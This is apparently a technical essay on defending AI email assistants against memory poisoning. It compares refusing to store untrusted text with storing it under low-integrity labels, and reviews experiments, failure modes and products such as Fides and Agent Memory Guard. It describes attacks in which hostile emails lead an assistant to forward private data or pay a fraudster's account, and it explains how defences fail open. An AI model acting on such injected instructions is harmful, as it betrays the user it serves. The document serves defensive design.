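| Rule for sending after reading email in the same session | Refuse to store | Store with a label |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 71%, measured | About 85%, estimated |
| Block all sending | About 56%, estimated | 71%, measured |
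| Check each argument | Not tested | Not tested |

In the first row, labelling still blocks sending after the assistant retrieves a tainted entry, but not after it reads today's email. Dictated replies should work again, which would raise the average from 71% to about 85%. This estimate is optimistic for RAG, because the program adds eight chunks from memory at every turn and a single tainted chunk would block the reply. Leaving out low-integrity entries by default would prevent most of these blocks.

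In the second row, refusal gets the same restriction on live email that labelling already had. It then also loses dictated replies, and its average falls to about 56%. Labelling leads by about 14 points in both rows because it keeps one more kind of task. The published averages tie because they compare refusal without the restriction to labelling with it.

The restriction also protects against immediate attacks, a benefit the attack figures hardly reflect. A hostile email may tell the assistant to forward private messages at once, without involving memory. Labelling blocks this because reading the email has already tainted the session, while refusal does nothing to stop it. The experiment counted only delayed attacks, so its results include the tasks lost to the restriction but almost none of this protection. A fair test would also include immediate attacks.

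The third row is the most useful for a developer, because a gate that checks each argument needn't block every message. When the user dictates a reply to the plumber, the text comes from her, and the recipient is the person whose email she chose to answer. A rule could allow that reply but reject a message to an address that appears only in a stored low-integrity entry, as the attacker's address does in the delayed attack. The gate would also have to check the reply's text, because an attacker who wrote the email she is answering doesn't need a new address and only has to get the assistant to add something private.

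Existing experiments cover parts of this row. Jiang and colleagues tested confirmation for individual arguments on the same email assistant, but their system also hides untrusted text from the main model, and they ran it on different models. Their high scores on ordinary tasks therefore don't show how much storing the memories contributed.

Ouyang and Hou compare two gates on the 13 mixed cases, but they don't include the refusal rule in that comparison. The AgentDojo benchmark has no memory across sessions, so the full comparison would need new tasks there. The email assistant from Das and colleagues already has memory across sessions, and its code is public.

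Other studies of memory defences have measured utility in ways that favour blocking. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, assistants with Memory Sandbox completed the ordinary task in all 63 attack-free conditions. But that task took place in one session and required no recall, so removing the recall tool couldn't reduce their performance. During attacks, however, one Qwen model never attempted the user's legitimate email in 40 sessions, because it halted when it couldn't call the missing tool.

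A better test would run all six combinations on the same models and memories, with the same entries retrieved. Its tasks would depend on facts found only in outside text, such as a plumber's new phone number. Half of these tasks should leave the source email in the inbox and half should delete it, because an assistant under the refusal rule can search the inbox again. If it usually finds the number that way, storing a labelled copy adds little. The test should also count every confirmation request, because a task completed after asking the user three times still leaves some of the work to her.

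## What the extra machinery costs

If the assistant can usually find the plumber's new number by searching the inbox again, keeping a labelled copy in memory is worthwhile only if it takes little extra machinery. The refusal rule needs only one flag per session, a list of the tools that can return outside text, and a check before each memory write. A low-integrity tier needs the same list, because the label depends on where the text came from, plus seven further parts.

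The table shows what goes wrong when each part is missing or faulty. A part fails open if the fault lets an attacker's text through, and fails closed if the fault blocks something harmless.

| Part | Example of a fault | How the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| A label on every copy of an entry | The search index returns the new account number without its label | Open if unlabelled entries count as trusted, closed if they count as untrusted |
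| Derivation links | A summary loses its connection to the email | Open under MemLineage's default, closed if entries without recorded parents count as untrusted |
| Rules for each tool | A developer adds a payment tool and forgets its rule | Open with a list of forbidden tools, closed with a list of permitted ones |
| Confirmation screen | The screen hides the account number, or never appears | Open if the user approves a value she can't see, closed if the program waits for an answer |
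| Expiry | The nightly clean-up job stops running | Open, unless retrieval also checks the date |
| Migration | Old memories have no labels | Open if the program trusts them, closed if it doesn't |
| Export and hand-over | Another agent receives the text without the label | Depends on the other agent's default |

In most rows, the developer's choice of default determines whether the system fails open or closed. Failing closed is safer, and users notice it because the assistant forgets something or asks an unnecessary question. A system that fails open seems to work normally until an attack succeeds.

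The rules for tools probably need the most upkeep. If an assistant has 20 tools with three arguments each, its developer has 60 arguments to make decisions about, and each new tool adds more. A single setting can also undo the labelling. In Agent Framework, the toolkit that includes Fides, a developer can declare that all of a tool's output is trusted or untrusted. According to Microsoft, this overrides the usual rule that output inherits the labels of the tool's inputs. The setting suits tools that fetch new data, but if a tool only checks or reformats its input, declaring its output trusted would let an attacker's text come out labelled as trusted.

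Confirmation screens need design work too. When Fides asks for approval, the user sees the name of the blocked tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft lists a fuller explanation of the reason for the request as future work, so a developer who wants the detailed payment prompt described earlier would have to build it.

### Memories from before the labels

An assistant that has been running for a year may have hundreds of memories and no record of where they came from. If the program marks them all as trusted, any poisoned entry among them gains a high-integrity label on the day the protection starts. *Memory security*, a community guide, instead blocks retrieval of entries without source and expiry tags. This is safe, but the assistant would lose access to all its existing memories on the day of the upgrade.

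A developer who has kept logs of old sessions can do better. For each memory, a program finds the session in which it was written and checks whether the assistant had already called a tool that returns outside text. If it hadn't, and any older memories in the context window also qualified for a high label, the memory gets a high label. The program has to work through the sessions in order, because a note from March may depend on one from January. If the store merges notes, an entry should get a high label only if every session that contributed to it passes the check.

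Without logs, the program could give every old memory a low-integrity label and restore trust one entry at a time. The plumber's account number would then have a low label even though the user typed it herself, and she would have to confirm it before her next payment to the plumber. The program could then keep a trusted copy. She would have to confirm only the old memories that affect a consequential action, which may be a small share of the total.

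The refusal rule needs no labels, but a developer who switches it on faces the same question of what to do with memories already in the store. The developer can keep them, including any that are poisoned, or clear the store and lose everything.

### Passing memories to another agent

Memories also have to keep their labels when one agent gives them to another or a user exports them to a different product. A text-only export loses the labels. As in the original store, the label needs its own field, but it now also needs a signature from a program that the recipient trusts, and both programs have to agree on what the label's values mean.

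A signature alone doesn't show whether a memory was trustworthy when it was stored. AWS's customer guidance, *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, recommends signing sensitive memory records and checking the signature on every read. AWS uses "integrity" to mean that nobody has altered a record since the program stored it. A fraudster's account number would pass this check as long as nobody changed its digits.

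The safest default is to treat every imported memory as low-integrity unless the receiving program recognises its signature and label. The user would then have to confirm some of her own statements again. A store exported under the refusal rule has less of this problem because it should contain no text from listed tools, but the receiving program still has to determine whether the rule was in force.

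### What memory defences cost when nobody attacks

Most of an assistant's traffic is harmless, so a defence that slightly damages every conversation could do more harm than the attacks it stops. *The Price of Safety*, from September 2026, measured this damage for four memory defences in the absence of attacks. It used the first 150 messages of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark that pairs conversations with questions about them. The assistant stored facts in Mem0, retrieved the ten closest matches for each question and answered from those. Each set-up answered 255 questions in each of three runs, always on the same small Gemini model, so that only the defence changed.

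The accuracy column covers the 200 questions that were answerable from the conversations. The other 55 tested whether the assistant would say it didn't know, and no defence had a detectable effect on those results.

| Defence | What it does | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Checks that blocked something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Rejects messages with phrases typical of prompt injection | +0.7 points | 0% | 0% |
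| Provenance check | Rejects messages that didn't come from the user | +0.8 points | 0% | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Asks a model whether each message is suspicious | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Reranker | Asks a model whether to trust each retrieved memory | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| All four together | Checks both storage and retrieval | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% at storage, 1.3% at retrieval |

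None of the defences made the assistant measurably worse, but the margins of error ran from 2.4 to 4.6 points either way, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The gains are probably noise. The provenance check blocked nothing, yet accuracy on one conversation rose by 9 points because the model extracted slightly different memories in each run. Anomaly detection blocked only three messages per run, but each block changed which facts the assistant stored afterwards. The 4.7-point gain with anomaly detection was not statistically significant in two of the three tests.

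The provenance check is the closest of the four to the refusal rule. It caused no loss on LoCoMo, but that result isn't evidence about the effect of refusal. LoCoMo's messages have no record of their origin, so the program treated all of them as the user's and the check had nothing to reject. On the email assistant, where sessions did contain outside text, the refusal rule cut the average share of completed tasks by 11 to 29 points.

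The reranker is the closest to a low-integrity tier, because it leaves memories in the store and restricts them at retrieval. But it evaluates each memory by its wording, and has no access to the question or the message the memory came from. Sanitisation and anomaly detection also rely on wording. None of the four defences keeps a lasting label, checks tool calls or prompts the user, so the study doesn't measure the overhead of a complete tier.

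Having a model judge every retrieved memory used roughly 3% more tokens in this set-up. Filtering by label should add almost none, because a program can read a stored label without calling a model. A low-integrity tier uses tokens for other steps, such as a judge that estimates influence or a second round of note-taking. Fides uses another model to read hidden text, which Microsoft counts as overhead, although hiding a long document also saves tokens in the main model.

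The accuracy figures also didn't show how often the reranker withheld memories. It dropped at least one for 14.9% of questions. A reviewer who didn't know the outcomes examined 50 of the dropped memories, and the study's author decided four unclear cases. Only two of the 50 deserved to be dropped. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of these cases the assistant gave a wrong answer where it had been right without the defence. In the other cases, the remaining memories were presumably sufficient. A fact that appears in only one email has no such backup, so anyone testing a tier should count withheld memories as well as wrong answers.

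*The Price of Safety* reports six implementation bugs, five of which produced plausible results instead of errors. In an earlier version of the code, if the model call behind a check kept failing, the program recorded the message as harmless or the memory as trusted, so unchecked content got past the defence unnoticed. The corrected version stops the run instead. The earlier version also reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from running the defended and undefended assistants on different models.

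### What developers can use by late 2026

No single product described here provides the whole tier. Fides has labels and a gate, but Microsoft documents no way to keep the labels in long-term memory. Fides is also experimental and, so far, available only for Python. Microsoft is considering labeling individual messages and weakening labels when the program compresses a long conversation. Weakening labels would need care, because a fraudster's account number is as dangerous in a summary as in the original conversation.

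Microsoft's general advice combines refusal with labels. *Manage agentic memory safety* tells developers to avoid creating memories automatically from untrusted sources, and to record the source, identity, time and model version with every entry. It also says the program must check each retrieved memory before using it. Its examples of data to keep out of memory include payment data, which would probably cover both of the plumber's account numbers. According to the page, these measures make the architecture more complex, add logs to store, slow retrieval and require design work on the user interface. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) likewise places protections in storage, retrieval, the model and user controls.

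Memory poisoning is also one of the ten main security risks for AI agents listed by OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its security guidance. In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida applies OWASP's nine guidelines on memory poisoning to a health assistant he built for himself. The guidelines include most parts of a tier: recording sources, expiring unverified memories, reviewing high-risk actions, and requiring two signs of trust before the program retrieves a high-impact memory. They also include not feeding an agent's own output back into trusted memory automatically. As Velida quotes them, they don't cover how a summary should inherit its label.

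OWASP's software for this risk, Agent Memory Guard, is mainly a filter. It screens reads and writes, then allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks them, and it can record what type of source an entry came from. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports that it caught 37 of 40 test attacks with a median delay of 59 millionths of a second, so simple rules evidently add almost no delay. It raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples, but so small a test is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22%. The detectors look for known patterns, so an ordinary sentence with a false account number would probably pass.

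AWS also relies on filtering. Its *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* advises developers to check everything that enters memory, including tool results, messages from other agents and merged notes. The program should block clearly harmful text and queue doubtful text for human review. This queue resembles a low-integrity tier in which nobody can use an entry until a reviewer approves it. A reviewer at the company that runs the assistant can spot an injected command but has no way of knowing whether the plumber changed banks.

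AWS seems to regard even its own recommendations as demanding. Its *Secure agent memory and state* describes five levels of maturity, and developers start checking a signature on every read and sending all writes through the same checks only at the fourth.

Anthropic reduced the influence of stored memories in Claude Code, its coding assistant, without labelling them. Researchers at Cisco had found that a malicious software package could plant text in the assistant's persistent memory. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), version 2.1.50 then removed user memories from the system prompt. Those memories no longer appear in the position the model trusts most, but the change doesn't distinguish the user's statements from a stranger's.

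A proposal from the security company Forcepoint comes close to a low-integrity tier. As TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes it, each memory would be stored with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the program would hold back the new one until the user decided. The risk score would rise for phrases such as "from now on", which an attacker can avoid, but also for anything about payments, whatever the source.

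| System | Status | Lasting record of origin? | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fides in Agent Framework | Available, experimental | Documented only within a run | Tool calls |
| OpenClaw | Available | Yes | Which notes it consolidates in the background |
| Agent Memory Guard | Available, open source | Class of source | Reads and writes, mostly by content |
| AWS's AgentCore Memory | Available | Not in AWS's security advice | Which agents can use which memories |
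| Forcepoint's design | Proposal | Yes | Risky or contradictory memories |
| MemLineage, TMA-NM and PerMIT | Research systems | Yes | Tool calls |

Among the available systems, OpenClaw comes closest to a full low-integrity tier, but it uses the record of origin to drop untrusted notes, which is more like refusing them than keeping them for limited use. The guidance from Microsoft, OWASP and AWS doesn't name any major consumer assistant with such a tier. ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude may still use low-integrity labels internally, since vendors don't have to describe them in security advice.

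### The case for refusing

An auditor can check the refusal rule in an afternoon. She reads the list of tools, confirms that every memory write passes through the check, then opens an email in a test session and verifies that nothing new is stored. To audit a low-integrity tier, she would have to follow labels through summaries, indexes and exports, and test the rules for each tool. A mistake in any of these might go unnoticed for months.

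Refusal also protects against unplanned changes. Suppose a low-integrity entry is harmless because the assistant can't send money, and a year later the developer adds a payment tool. The entry is still in the store, so safety now depends on the new tool's rule. Under refusal, the entry would never have been stored.

Storing less also lowers the risk of exposing private data, which is partly why RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once a system no longer needs it. Emails contain other people's private details as well as the user's. A low-integrity tier stores more of these details, and the system must be able to find them when someone asks for deletion.

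The usual reply is that people may switch off a rule that makes an assistant keep forgetting things, and the rule then protects nobody. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Fides has a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, and Microsoft suggests leaving enforcement off until false alarms fall to an acceptable level. Microsoft therefore seems to expect developers to resist a rule that interferes with their work, but this doesn't show how many of them disable one, or whether users would.

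A developer who expects people to abandon an inconvenient defence should expect it of the tier as well as of refusal. Velida left out trust scores because he considered them unnecessary for a project with one user. He set no expiry date for stored conversations because he uses the assistant only occasionally, and he had not yet built the content checks. These are all parts of a tier or a filter, and he doesn't mention forgetting too much as a reason for leaving any of them out. Users may also tire of confirmation requests and start approving everything.

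### Choosing between them

Refusing to store untrusted memories is better when the assistant can search the original text again later. It also suits a small team that can't maintain rules for every tool, an assistant whose tools change often, and a memory product that discards labels when it rewrites notes. In all these cases, the program should still save the user's own messages if it can identify them reliably.

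A full low-integrity tier makes sense when users regularly need outside facts that the assistant can't look up again, such as a detail from a web page that has since changed. The developer must also control every route into memory and every tool call, because one unlabelled route can undo the protection on the others. A stable set of tools keeps the rules manageable. Payments and other costly actions should have a trusted second source or a user who can practically check the information.

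A middle option is to keep outside facts for display only. The program stores a passage from the plumber's email with a low label and an expiry date, and shows it to the user when her question matches, but never gives it to the model. The model therefore can't summarise the passage or use it in a tool call, so the program needs no derivation links, influence estimates or rules for tool arguments. The user can still see the plumber's new number and ring him herself, but the assistant can't ring him for her or plan around his appointment.

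Before building a low-integrity tier, a developer could run the refusal rule for a few weeks and count how often the assistant searches again for something it has already read, and how often that search fails. Frequent failures would justify the tier. If the searches nearly always succeed, the labelled copies would mostly duplicate the inbox.
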